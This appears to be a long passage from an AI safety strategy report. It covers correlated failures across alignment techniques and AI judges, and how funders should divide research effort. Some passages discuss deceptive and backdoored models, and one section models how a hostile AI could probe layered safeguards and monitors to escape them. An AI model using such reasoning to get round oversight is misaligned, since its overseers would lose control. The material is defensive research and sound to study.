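RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven failure modes: capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation and generalisation. These are the only five that RLHF is prone to, so adding the other two techniques doesn't protect against any of its failure modes. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to a common origin. All three techniques require few extra resources beyond the usual way of building a model, in which developers first train it on a mass of text and then adjust its behaviour, and all three rely on evaluation being easier than generation.

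Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Debate covers deception, and representation engineering covers capability, collusion, emergent misalignment and evaluation. Generalisation is the only problem on which both fail.

Some made-up numbers illustrate how much this helps. Suppose that, leaving aside the safety tax, each of the other six conditions has an independent 5% chance of arising and, if it arises, always defeats the techniques prone to it. The trio fails together if any of its five shared conditions arises, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The pair fails together about 6% of the time. Generalisation accounts for 5 percentage points of that, and the rest comes from cases in which deception defeats representation engineering while some other condition defeats debate.

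Covering each condition separately isn't enough, because two conditions can arise together, and some probably would. For example, a system that deceives its trainers seems more likely than most to collude with another system. If deception and collusion always occurred together, the chance of both approaches failing would rise from 6% to nearly 10%.

The safety tax combines differently from the other conditions. If one of two techniques withstands deception, the pair does too, but adding a technique with a low tax doesn't lower the tax of the other. If developers decide that debate's tax is too high, they are left with only representation engineering, which doesn't withstand deception. A high tax can also leave an agenda without funding.

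Techniques can serve as layers only if they also work on the same system. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering are easy to combine. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a system acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, and it is unknown whether Scientist AI is compatible with the rest. The pair that looks good in the table is therefore a proposal for research, which is how Dung and Mai present it. A technique that can't be combined with the others may still be worth keeping in reserve.

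The analysis also leaves out monitoring, safety testing and outside controls to keep it manageable. The table is a reason to worry about relying on today's training methods alone, but it provides little evidence about a developer that combines them with a good monitor.

### People working separately make the same mistakes

Some experimental evidence suggests that standard safety methods fail together. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues, who planted a "backdoor", a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in a model. Training on examples of good behaviour, RLHF and training against deliberate attacks could not reliably remove it, even in combination.

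The best-known test of independence comes from software engineering. In the late 1970s engineers proposed having several teams write the same critical program separately, then using the answer most versions gave. They expected the versions to contain different mistakes, so the majority would be right. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the mistakes were in fact different.

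Knight and Leveson gave students at two universities, in Virginia and California, the same specification for a small anti-missile program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 accepted programs on a million more random cases and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

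Individually, six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. That is about 100 standard deviations above the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, several students checking whether three points lie on a straight line forgot one of the two angles that show it. Programs from different universities shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of the common ones. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places even without talking to each other. Alignment researchers do talk to each other, so their mistakes are unlikely to be more independent.

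No more than eight programs ever failed together, so a vote among all 27 would have been right every time, and the experiment does not show that redundancy is useless. Knight and Leveson stress that they tested one small problem, and that their result only means that several versions may be less reliable than the theory of independence predicts. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it.

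If a thousand tests produce no joint failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence. Confirming a rate of one in ten billion would take about 30 billion tests without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when lives depend on extreme reliability, experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent, and that the arguments for assuming it without experimental support are too weak.

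### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

According to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), AI has made programs so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with many versions of the same program. Whether AI models make different mistakes also matters for AI safety, because RLAIF, debate and some forms of weak-to-strong training use one AI to check or teach another. If both have the same blind spot, the check fails as it would if they were colluding.

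*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how similar models' mistakes are. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so raw agreement is weak evidence that they fail together. The measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance at the models' levels of accuracy from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest value that difference could take. A score of zero means that the models agree no more than independent ones would. Two wrong answers count as agreement only if they are the same.

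One study sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions, then compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. AI checkers may therefore become less independent just as their work becomes too difficult for people to check.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a more capable Llama model 67%. In a separate experiment on weak-to-strong training, stronger models gained more from weaker supervisors that differed from them. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without making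 it worse.

The source of shared mistakes is not always visible. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

Adding more judges doesn't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine leading models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. A panel of *k* judges is worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) independent votes, where *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Here *r*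 was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. Adding any number of judges with the same average correlation could never raise the total above about 2.6.

It is tempting to conclude that a developer should choose the most different checker it can find. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why that can disappoint. If two checkers miss a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *r*, both miss it with probability

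*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two checkers each miss 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will miss 3.7% of the claims. Cutting the correlation to 0.2 reduces that to 2.8%, but halving each checker's error rate instead reduces it to 1.7%. Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in practice with 15 models from five families. With one method of reading a model's internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

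This qualifies Dung and Mai's advice that researchers should often prefer techniques with unusual failure modes to more reliable ones that fail alongside the rest. They are right when there are many layers, because the shared cause then accounts for most of the risk that they all fail. If there are only two, the money may be better spent on making each one more reliable.

### How much sameness depends on the comparison

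Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, challenge the evidence on similar models. They argue that a researcher who claims models agree too much must choose a baseline for how much they ought to agree. The earlier studies by Goel and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues accounted for the models' accuracy but not for the difficulty of each question. Even independent models will succeed and fail together when some questions are harder than others.

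Jo and colleagues reanalysed two collections of test results, covering 72 and 451 models. When they added question difficulty to the baseline, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

However, they infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it just look hard, and the shared weakness can go undetected. To show this, Jo and colleagues trained 40 programs of a single type to predict people's incomes. These near-copies seemed almost uncorrelated when analysed alone, and their similarity showed up only once the researchers added other types of program to the comparison.

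This may be why Kohli reached a different result on difficulty. His panel was right 72% of the time, while independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time, and difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. But he measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about a question, so a question that people find easy but every AI gets wrong counts as a shared AI error.

Someone deciding whether to trust a set of safeguards can ignore part of this dispute. Knight and Leveson noted that, in operation, it matters that their programs fail on the same input, whatever the reason. The baseline matters for fixing the problem. If three monitors all miss an attack because it is hard to spot, the developer needs a better monitor. If they miss it because they learned from the same data, a monitor of about the same quality trained on different data could catch it.

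### An opponent that looks for the gap

This section has so far treated failures as accidents. Unlike a nuclear reactor, an intelligent system trying to escape its safeguards could search for a situation in which all of them fail, even one that rarely arises by chance. If it can, how often the safeguards fail together in ordinary tests matters little.

How much it helps that the system does not know its defences depends on what it can learn from failed attempts, and on whether these set off an alarm. Suppose five layers each stop nine attacks out of ten, independently, so that one blind attack in 100,000 gets through:

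- If the system can make 100,000 blind attempts without anyone noticing, it has a 63% chance of success.
- If it can also tell which layer stopped it, it can defeat them one at a time. That takes about ten attempts per layer, or 50 in all.
- If each failed attempt has an even chance of alerting people who then shut the system down, its chance of success falls to about one in 5,000, even though it can tell which layer stopped it. Without that knowledge, it falls to about one in 50,000.

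In this example the alarm helps far more than the secrecy, which is fortunate because secrecy is hard to keep. Researchers publish their safety methods, developers train models on public text, and anyone who steals a model's weights can practise against copies of the safeguards in private. A developer can probably keep some details secret, such as which monitor is running on a given day. An alarm is only useful if people act on it and the system cannot do irreversible harm on its first successful attempt.

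The objection also applies more to some protections than to others. Barriers such as monitors only face a hostile system if training has already failed to prevent one. In the engineers' formula, a system that is hostile and clever enough is itself a shared cause, because it threatens every layer that depends on its ignorance or cooperation. The chance of disaster is then at least the chance of building such a system multiplied by its chance of winning. For the systems Yudkowsky and Soares fear, that chance of winning is close to 1, so extra layers barely reduce the risk. Differences between layers still help against a less capable system that makes mistakes and gets caught. Nobody knows how capable a system must be before extra layers make little difference, so it is worth asking whether each protection would hold against a system that knew how the protection worked.

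### Filling in a table for real decisions

A funder or laboratory can make a more useful version of the table for its own choices. The weaknesses of the existing one suggest how:

1. Write down what has to be true for each protection to work, including what people have to do, such as pay for it or respond to its warnings. Phrase each condition so that someone could later tell whether it held.
2. Have at least two people judge every entry separately, and write a sentence of reasons for each before they compare. Build the table from those sentences, so that text and table cannot drift apart. Treat "unknown" as "yes" until there is evidence.
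3. Replace "yes" and "no" with a rough chance of failure. A "non-negligible" chance could be 2% or 90%. Since nobody knows how likely the conditions are, try several sets of numbers and see which conclusions survive.
4. Look for conditions that defeat every protection, and then for pairs of conditions that would do so together.
5. Create the conditions on purpose where that is safe, for example by planting a backdoor or by training two models to collude. Run all the protections on the same cases and count how often every one of them fails.
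6. Repeat the tests with attackers who know how each protection works.

In step 5, it is important to count joint failures directly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 67 leading models and found that correlations between pairs of models understated how often all of them failed at once, by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on open-ended problems.

### Signs of false variety

Some sets of protections look more varied than they are, and one warning sign is that different methods have the same effect. For example, researchers proposed "unlearning", which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Goel and colleagues point to later work that found the two functionally similar, so using both may add little protection over using one.

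A shared model or source of data is another sign that approaches would fail together. Three monitors from different suppliers may all run on the same underlying model, and two training methods may learn from the same group of raters. Buyers can tell little about this from a supplier's name, so they have to ask what each product runs on and what data went into it.

It is also suspicious if the protections never disagree, because copies of a single check would never disagree either. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. Gorbett and colleagues offer an easy way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers, which is to ask two models separately about a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models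 accept both statements, they share an error. The test misses cases in which both models confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one, so passing it proves little.

The most direct check is to switch off one protection in testing and see whether more attacks get through. If none do, over a wide enough range of attacks, the protection was probably duplicating another. Goel and colleagues suggest that funders measure how similar models become after different safety treatments, to find out whether the research projects behind those treatments are really separate bets.

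## Dividing money and people among approaches

Once a funder has some idea which approaches would fail together, it has to decide how much to give each one. The resulting division of money, people or trust is called a portfolio. The term comes from finance, as does the best-known theory of how to choose a portfolio. Part of that theory applies to research, but its central trade-off does not.

### What investors are trading off

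Investors who followed the usual rule of seeking the highest expected return would put everything into the single best share, yet sensible investors spread their money. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, argued that they do so because they also dislike variance, the average squared distance between the actual return and the expected one.

If an investor puts a fraction *x* into one share and the rest into another, the expected return is the weighted average of the two. The variance is

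*x*²σ₁² + (1 − *x*)²σ₂² + 2*x*(1 − *x*)ρσ₁σ₂

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two returns (the square roots of their variances), and ρ is the correlation between the returns.

Suppose both shares have an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Splitting the money equally leaves the expected return at 10%. If the shares are uncorrelated, the standard deviation drops to about 14 points. At a correlation of 0.5 it drops only to about 17, and at a correlation of 1 it stays at 20.

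Because of the last term of the formula, Markowitz considered a portfolio of sixty railway shares poorly diversified. Firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time, so a portfolio of the same size that included some utilities and mines would be better diversified. In *Markowitz Revisited*, Markowitz (1976) called this limit on diversification the "law of the average covariance". If every pair of shares in the example had a correlation of 0.5, adding more shares could never bring the standard deviation below 14 points. Kohli's panel of AI judges had the same kind of limit.

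### Why a safety funder has a different problem

A safety funder mostly wants at least one approach to succeed, and minimising variance is the wrong way to pursue that. If a research programme either succeeds, with probability *p*, or fails, the variance of its outcome is *p*(1 − *p*). A programme that is certain to fail therefore has no variance, while raising *p* from 10% to 40% raises the variance from 0.09 to 0.24, even though the change is clearly an improvement.

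The case for backing only the favourite depends on an assumption that Markowitz put in a footnote, that the return on a share does not depend on the investor's own portfolio. This is reasonable for someone buying a few railway shares, but less so for a research funder, because the hundredth person on a problem usually adds less than the first.

The case for spreading depends on these diminishing returns. Suppose agenda A would have a 60% chance of success with 100 researchers, agenda B would have a 30% chance with the same 100, and each researcher adds the same amount to an agenda's chance. With 70 on A and 30 on B, the chances are 42% and 9%. If their successes are independent, the chance of at least one is 47%, which is worse than the 60% from putting everyone on A. So even with independent successes, spreading helps only when the more promising agenda has begun to run out of useful work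 for extra people.

### Kitcher's chemists

The philosopher Philip Kitcher worked out the research version of the problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-ray photographs are more likely to work. All the chemists therefore use them, nobody tries building models, and the structure has still not been found.

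Each chemist's choice makes sense on its own, but together their choices have left the second method untried. Kitcher saw the same danger in choices between theories. In the 1920s and 1930s, geologists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could move the continents. A few, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift anyway, and Kitcher thought their stubbornness was good for the science.

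In the simpler of Kitcher's two models, a method with *n* people working on it succeeds with probability

*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*))

The ceiling, *p*, is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort. The other parameter, *k*, determines how quickly adding people raises that chance towards *p*.

This example divides 100 researchers between agenda A, which has a ceiling of 0.6, and agenda B, which has a ceiling of 0.3. With *k* set at 1/25, every 25 people added to an agenda close about 63% of the remaining gap to its ceiling. The last three columns show the chance that at least one agenda succeeds, under different assumptions about how the two are related.

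| Researchers on A / B | A succeeds | B succeeds | Independent successes | Only one can be right | B succeeds only when A does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0.589 | 0 | 0.589 | 0.589 | 0.589 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.584 | 0.099 | 0.625 | 0.683 | 0.584 |
| 70 / 30 | 0.564 | 0.210 | 0.655 | 0.773 | 0.564 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.519 | 0.259 | 0.644 | 0.778 | 0.519 |

If the two agendas succeed or fail independently, moving 30 of the 100 researchers from A to the weaker agenda, B, raises the chance that at least one agenda succeeds from 0.589 to 0.655. The chance rises because the hundredth researcher on A adds less than 0.05 percentage points, while the first on B adds nearly half a point, even after allowing for cases in which A would have succeeded anyway.

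The exact split matters much less than whether B gets any researchers. The best split is 66 to 34, which gives 0.656, and an equal split is only about one point worse. Moving the first ten people to B achieves more than half of the possible gain. A funder therefore doesn't need to work out whether B should get 25 researchers or 40.

Kitcher assumed that both methods could not succeed, which he admitted was a nontrivial simplification. That is the most favourable case for spreading, because all of B's successes then come where A fails. His formula for the best number of people on A is

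*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

where *N* is the total number of people and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two ceilings. Here it gives 59 on A and 41 on B, for a chance of 0.785.

If B can succeed only when A does, the gain from splitting disappears. The chance that at least one succeeds is then just A's chance, and every researcher moved to B lowers it. Most real pairs fall between these extremes. At 70 to 30, the split beats concentration if more than about one in eight of B's successes would come in cases where A fails. That is a fairly low threshold, and the tests for correlated failure give some idea of whether B meets it.

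Researchers have different skills, which the example leaves out. Someone who is excellent at interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) may be mediocre at economics. If the 30 people on B are only half as productive there, the chance of success is 0.623. Splitting is still better, but the gain is about half as large. Recruiting newcomers whose skills suit B would avoid this loss.

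### Getting people to take the less popular job

A researcher can believe that B will probably fail and still decide to work on it. Kitcher doubted that someone who only wanted to reach the truth themselves would do so, but he thought vanity might help. Suppose everyone wants the prize for solving the problem, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. As A gets crowded, an ambitious researcher does better by switching to B. In the example, researchers would settle at 75 on A and 25 on B, which is close to the best split whether the methods' successes are independent or mutually exclusive.

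This works only if the rewards depend on solving the problem. Where a company pays researchers a salary to improve its next product, a crowded agenda may pay as well as one with few researchers. Researchers also need to know roughly how many others are working on each agenda and how likely each is to succeed, a demanding assumption that Kitcher defended as an idealisation.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust such models. Michael Weisberg reports on the project page *Division of Cognitive Labor* that when he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions in Kitcher's model, its behaviour changed qualitatively. They built a different model, in which scientists explore a landscape of research approaches. *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) then argued that Weisberg and Muldoon had made errors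 and had not shown that dividing the work helps. A funder should probably use the arithmetic to see which considerations matter, not to decide exactly how many researchers to fund.

### When half a team achieves nothing

The earlier formula assumes diminishing returns at every team size. Suppose instead that an agenda achieves nothing with fewer than 80 researchers and follows the formula with 80 or more. A 70/30 split then has no chance of success. With 80 researchers on A and 20 on B, the chance is 0.576, and the 20 on B contribute nothing. The best choice is to put all 100 on A, which raises the chance to 0.589.

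Kitcher's second model is a smoother version of this, in which progress is slow at first, speeds up once enough people have joined, and slows again as the method nears its full potential. If each method needs less than half of the workforce to reach that potential, the community should divide. If the better method could use the whole workforce or more, everyone should join it. In between, the answer depends on how much more promising one method is than the other.

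AI safety researchers have had a version of this argument about their own field. Those in favour of spreading appeal to finance. If the whole field backs the option with the highest expected value and that option fails, the field fails. They give reinforcement learning as an example. Early safety researchers put a very large share of their effort into it because it looked like the most promising path to general AI, while the wider field was doing more with deep learning. (The example has aged oddly, since developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning to train large language models.)

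The argument against spreading resources as investors do is that the analogy with finance is mistaken. Investors give up some expected return to reduce variance, whereas people trying to prevent a catastrophe should make it as unlikely as possible. The best division then depends on whether each extra person in an area adds more or less than the last. The first few may add more, because it is very hard to do research alone, and safety is so small compared with the rest of machine learning that diminishing returns may not have set in yet. Alignment work might also be useless until it is fully mature, in which case it could be right to put all of it into the path most likely to lead to general AI.

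The critics are right about variance, but their conclusion depends on strongly increasing returns. In the example, concentration is best because two agendas cannot both reach the 80-person threshold. If the threshold were 50, they could, and an equal split would still beat concentration by 0.644 to 0.589. Splitting is also better in a larger field. With 200 researchers and the original threshold of 80, putting 100 on each agenda gives 0.710, while putting all 200 on A gives 0.600. Critical mass is therefore a good reason for a small field to concentrate, but a weaker one as the field grows.

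Few agendas plausibly need 80% of the people in AI safety. A handful of people can do theoretical work, while experiments on large models may take a team of engineers and a lot of computing power, so it makes sense to estimate each agenda's minimum needs separately.

The two sides also agree more than the dispute suggests, since the critics accept that variety is probably worthwhile for the information it brings, and the supporters accept that individuals should specialise. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "we need a portfolio of different things" to give people more confidence that systems are safe. This is mainly an argument for using several checks on the same system, so it supports defence in depth more directly than it supports any particular division of researchers.

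### Building several prototypes at once

Military planners faced a similar choice in the 1950s. The economist Richard Nelson, then at RAND, studied when the US Air Force should pay for competing designs. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he found that competing designs are most worth funding when the technical advance is large, the best design is very uncertain, and a prototype costs little compared with the complete system.

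He gave a numerical example in 1961, which Scherer (2011) sets out and criticises in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. The Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. It has a 40% chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to complete. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force tests all its prototypes at the same time and then completes one, choosing a good design if it has one.

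| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because with a second the Air Force can often avoid completing a bad design. If a month's delay costs $1 million, building three is best.

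Scherer's main complaint is that Nelson ignored trying designs one after another. The Air Force could build one prototype, start a second only if the first was bad, and a third only if the second was too. That would cost $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but take 65.7 months. This is better than building three prototypes at once if a month's delay costs less than about $540,000. The right amount of parallel work therefore depends heavily on urgency, which for AI safety means how soon dangerous systems will arrive.

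RAND's economists concluded that the benefit of further parallel attempts fell quickly after three or four, which is consistent with each attempt having a 40% chance of success. Long shots can justify many more attempts. In one of Scherer's calculations, each attempt costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success is worth $25,000 a year for about 25 years. If all the attempts must run at once, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66% chance of at least one success. With two rounds, a success in the first makes the second unnecessary, so the best plan allows up to 174 attempts and raises the chance to 83%.

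Alignment research looks more like the second case than the first, at least in its early stages, which is an argument for funding dozens of small projects. But the calculation assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently and that somebody will notice a success.

### Three ways of separating uranium

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, is a famous example of parallel development. One of its hardest problems was obtaining uranium-235, which makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium and is nearly identical to the rest. According to Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, scientists had identified seven ways to separate it by 1941, and the project eventually used three.

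Nobody could have reliably picked the winners. As Scherer recounts, the authorities backed five routes to bomb material, including those that produced plutonium, and in May 1942 they expected each to cost about $100 million. Their ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the two favourites were gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge, but the centrifuge proved intractable and the project cancelled its production plant in November 1942. Poorer countries later came to prefer the centrifuge, so the method was sound but could not be made to work in time.

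Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the cost of the three uranium plants up to the end of 1945, in the dollars of the time:

| Plant and method | Cost | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| S-50, thermal diffusion | $16 million | Slightly enriched natural uranium |
| K-25, gaseous diffusion | $512 million | Enriched it further |
| Y-12, electromagnetic separation | $478 million | Brought it to the level needed for a bomb |

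The two large plants each cost about five times the 1942 estimate for a route. A funder that relies on researchers' own budgets should also expect overruns, though smaller ones.

The table also shows the benefit of combining approaches. Kitcher's and Nelson's models leave this out because they treat the approaches as rivals, of which only one needs to succeed. The three uranium plants started as alternatives and ended up as stages of one process. S-50 was added late, in 1944, and could not have made bomb material alone, but it cost only 3% as much as K-25 and gave the other plants a better starting material. Lenfle's main point is that managers can combine approaches or add new ones along the way, as well as choose between them.

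Someone judging an alignment agenda should therefore ask both whether it could solve the problem alone and what it could add to the others. Dung and Mai, for example, propose pairing debate with representation engineering. A programme may also need to pay someone to combine the results of different agendas, because separate teams with separate grants have little reason to do it.

The Manhattan Project is a single, unusual success. It had about $2 billion and wartime urgency, and writers on parallel development chose it as an example because it worked. Its scientists could also measure how much uranium-235 each plant produced. Nobody can measure the alignment of a future system that way, so it is harder to know which approaches to expand.

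### When nobody trusts the probabilities

The calculations above need figures such as 0.6 and 0.3, and under deep uncertainty the parties won't agree on them. The minimax-regret rule is one way to choose without them. An option's regret in a given future is the gap between what it achieves there and what the best available option would have achieved. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

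Take again the choice between an agenda A that suits AI systems resembling today's and an agenda B that suits systems that don't, this time with invented chances of success:

| Option | Systems resemble today's | Systems do not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 60% | 5% | 35 points |
| All on B | 10% | 40% | 50 points |
| Half on each | 45% | 30% | 15 points |

If the funder puts everything on A and systems turn out to be different, it gets 5% instead of the 40% B would have given, a regret of 35 points. An even split is always worse than the best choice in hindsight, but by at most 15 points, so the rule selects it.

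The rule does not require a probability for each future, but someone still has to estimate how well each option would do in each one, and these estimates can be just as contentious.

In robust decision making, which Lempert and others developed at RAND, analysts consider probabilities only at the end. They first test a plan in many simulated futures, look for what the futures where it fails have in common, change the plan to cope with them, and test it again. They then ask how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be for another plan to be preferable.

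In the small example, an equal split between A and B has the best expected result if the probability that systems will resemble today's is between about 22% and 62%. An adviser who puts it at 90% would rather put everything on A, and one who puts it at 20% would rather put everything on B. Compared with each adviser's preferred choice, the equal split lowers the expected result by 11 points by the first adviser's estimate and by only 1 point by the second's. They can now discuss whether 11 points is too much to give up for agreement, which is easier than settling what future AI will be like.

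The standard objection is that these methods depend on which futures are on the list, so whoever writes the list can decide the result, perhaps without noticing. Suppose someone adds a third future, in which an agenda achieves little without the whole budget. Spending everything on A then has a 50% chance of success, spending everything on B has a 5% chance, and splitting the budget equally has none. The largest regret of the equal split rises from 15 points to 50, while A's stays at 35, so the rule now selects A.

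Adding an option can also cause trouble. In the original example with two futures, suppose the funder could also choose agenda C, which has no chance of success if systems resemble today's and a 90% chance if they don't. C increases the regret of every other option in the second future. The largest regrets are now 85 points for A, 50 for B, and 60 for both C and the equal split. Adding C therefore makes the rule select B instead of the equal split, even though the funder won't fund C.

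Robust decision making is less prone to this problem because it tests many more futures and doesn't have to use regret. But analysts still decide what to vary in their simulations, and the simulations don't cover possibilities that no analyst has thought of.

A partial remedy is to have people who disagree write the list. Each camp could describe a future in which only its own agenda works, and another in which the proposed split does badly. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends regular "calibration audits", which compare researchers' forecasts with what happened, and plainly stating the conditions under which each result holds. Audits can show whose predictions about next year's experiments deserve more weight, which is at least relevant to next year's budget, although they can't test forecasts about superintelligence before it exists.

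### How a split goes wrong

An equal split lets a committee avoid an argument, and it does little harm when the approaches are roughly comparable, as the 50/50 row of the first table shows. It does more harm when one approach is much weaker. If B's ceiling were 0.05 instead of 0.3, an equal split would lower the chance of success from 0.589 to 0.540. The best split would put about eight people on B and gain almost nothing from it, so the funder could reasonably leave B out.

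Whether a split is equal also depends on what people count. If five of six agendas share an assumption, a fund that gives each agenda the same amount has put five-sixths of its money on that assumption. It is better to divide the money among assumptions first, and then among the agendas that share each one.

Another mistake is to make grants too small to finish anything. If the Alignment Project had divided its £27 million equally among its more than 800 applicants, each would have received less than £34,000, which would not pay a researcher for a year in most places, and hardly anyone could have completed a project. A funder can avoid this by asking applicants for the minimum grant they would need to produce a usable result, then giving each at least that much or nothing. Kitcher noticed a related problem among researchers. One person who leaves a crowded method may achieve nothing alone,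 so he suggested that a laboratory director move a whole group at once.

A small funder can also go wrong by copying the portfolio that the whole field ought to have. Suppose 90 researchers already work on A and nobody works on B, and a new funder can pay for ten more. Putting all ten on B would do more good than copying the field's ideal split with nine on A and one on B, because it would bring the field to 90/10, with a 0.625 chance of success in the independent case. The funder's trustees should understand beforehand that its grants would then all depend on one agenda and would probably produce nothing.

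Finally, a funder can spend everything on the first round. In Nelson's two-prototype example, the prototypes account for $20 million of the expected cost of $88 million, and the other $68 million goes to completing the chosen design. A research programme that spends its whole budget on sixty opening grants may find a promising result and have no money left to develop it.

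## Deciding how long to keep testing alternatives

A funder that holds back money for later rounds still has to decide when to stop testing and put all its remaining money into the approach that looks best. Another test might show that a neglected approach is better, but it uses time and money that could have gone to the current favourite. This choice between testing uncertain options and using the one that looks best now is called the explore-exploit trade-off.

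### A gambler with a few trials left

Statisticians study the trade-off through bandit problems, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines that pay out at different rates and can learn about each one only by playing it.

Suppose one option is known to succeed 60% of the time, and another is untested, with a success rate equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The untested option will succeed half the time on average, so the known option is better if only one trial is left. With more trials left, the result of testing the other option can improve later choices. One success raises the best estimate of its success rate from 1/2 to 2/3, and one failure lowers it to 1/3.

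With three trials left, staying with the known option gives 1.8 expected successes. Trying the untested option first works out as follows:

- The first trial gives 0.5 expected successes.
- If it fails, the gambler returns to the known option for the other two trials and expects 1.2 from them.
- If it succeeds, the gambler plays the untested option again, staying with it after another success and switching after a failure. The two trials give 2/3 + (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 0.6), or 1.367.

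The total is 0.5 + (0.5 × 1.2) + (0.5 × 1.367), or 1.783, which is slightly worse than 1.8. With one more trial the order reverses:

| Trials left | Known option throughout | Untested option first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.200 | 1.133 |
| 3 | 1.800 | 1.783 |
| 4 | 2.400 | 2.433 |
| 10 | 6.000 | 6.369 |

The options are the same in every row, but the rows differ in how much time the gambler would have to benefit from a good discovery. For the same reason, a gambler who has seen one success and one failure from the unknown option should keep testing it if eight trials remain, but return to the known option if only two remain.

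The Gittins index is a general solution for larger problems. It scores each option by the success rate that a fully known alternative would need to be equally attractive, and the gambler always plays the option with the highest score. If every trial has a 50% chance of being the last, an untested option scores about 0.56. The score rises to 0.70 if that chance is 10%, and to 0.87 if it is 1%. So someone who expects about a hundred more trials should prefer an untested option to one known to work 85% of the time.

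The proof needs strict conditions. The gambler tries one option at a time, and a trial of one gives no information about the others. Options don't change while nobody is playing them, and switching carries no penalty. The gambler also has no fixed deadline, only a constant chance of stopping or a constant discount on future rewards. AI safety research doesn't meet most of these conditions. Teams work in parallel, a discovery about what goes on inside models may help several agendas at once, and retraining people is slow. The index can therefore show which way a change in the horizon should shift a decision, but it isn't much use for setting a budget.

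### From one gambler to a whole field

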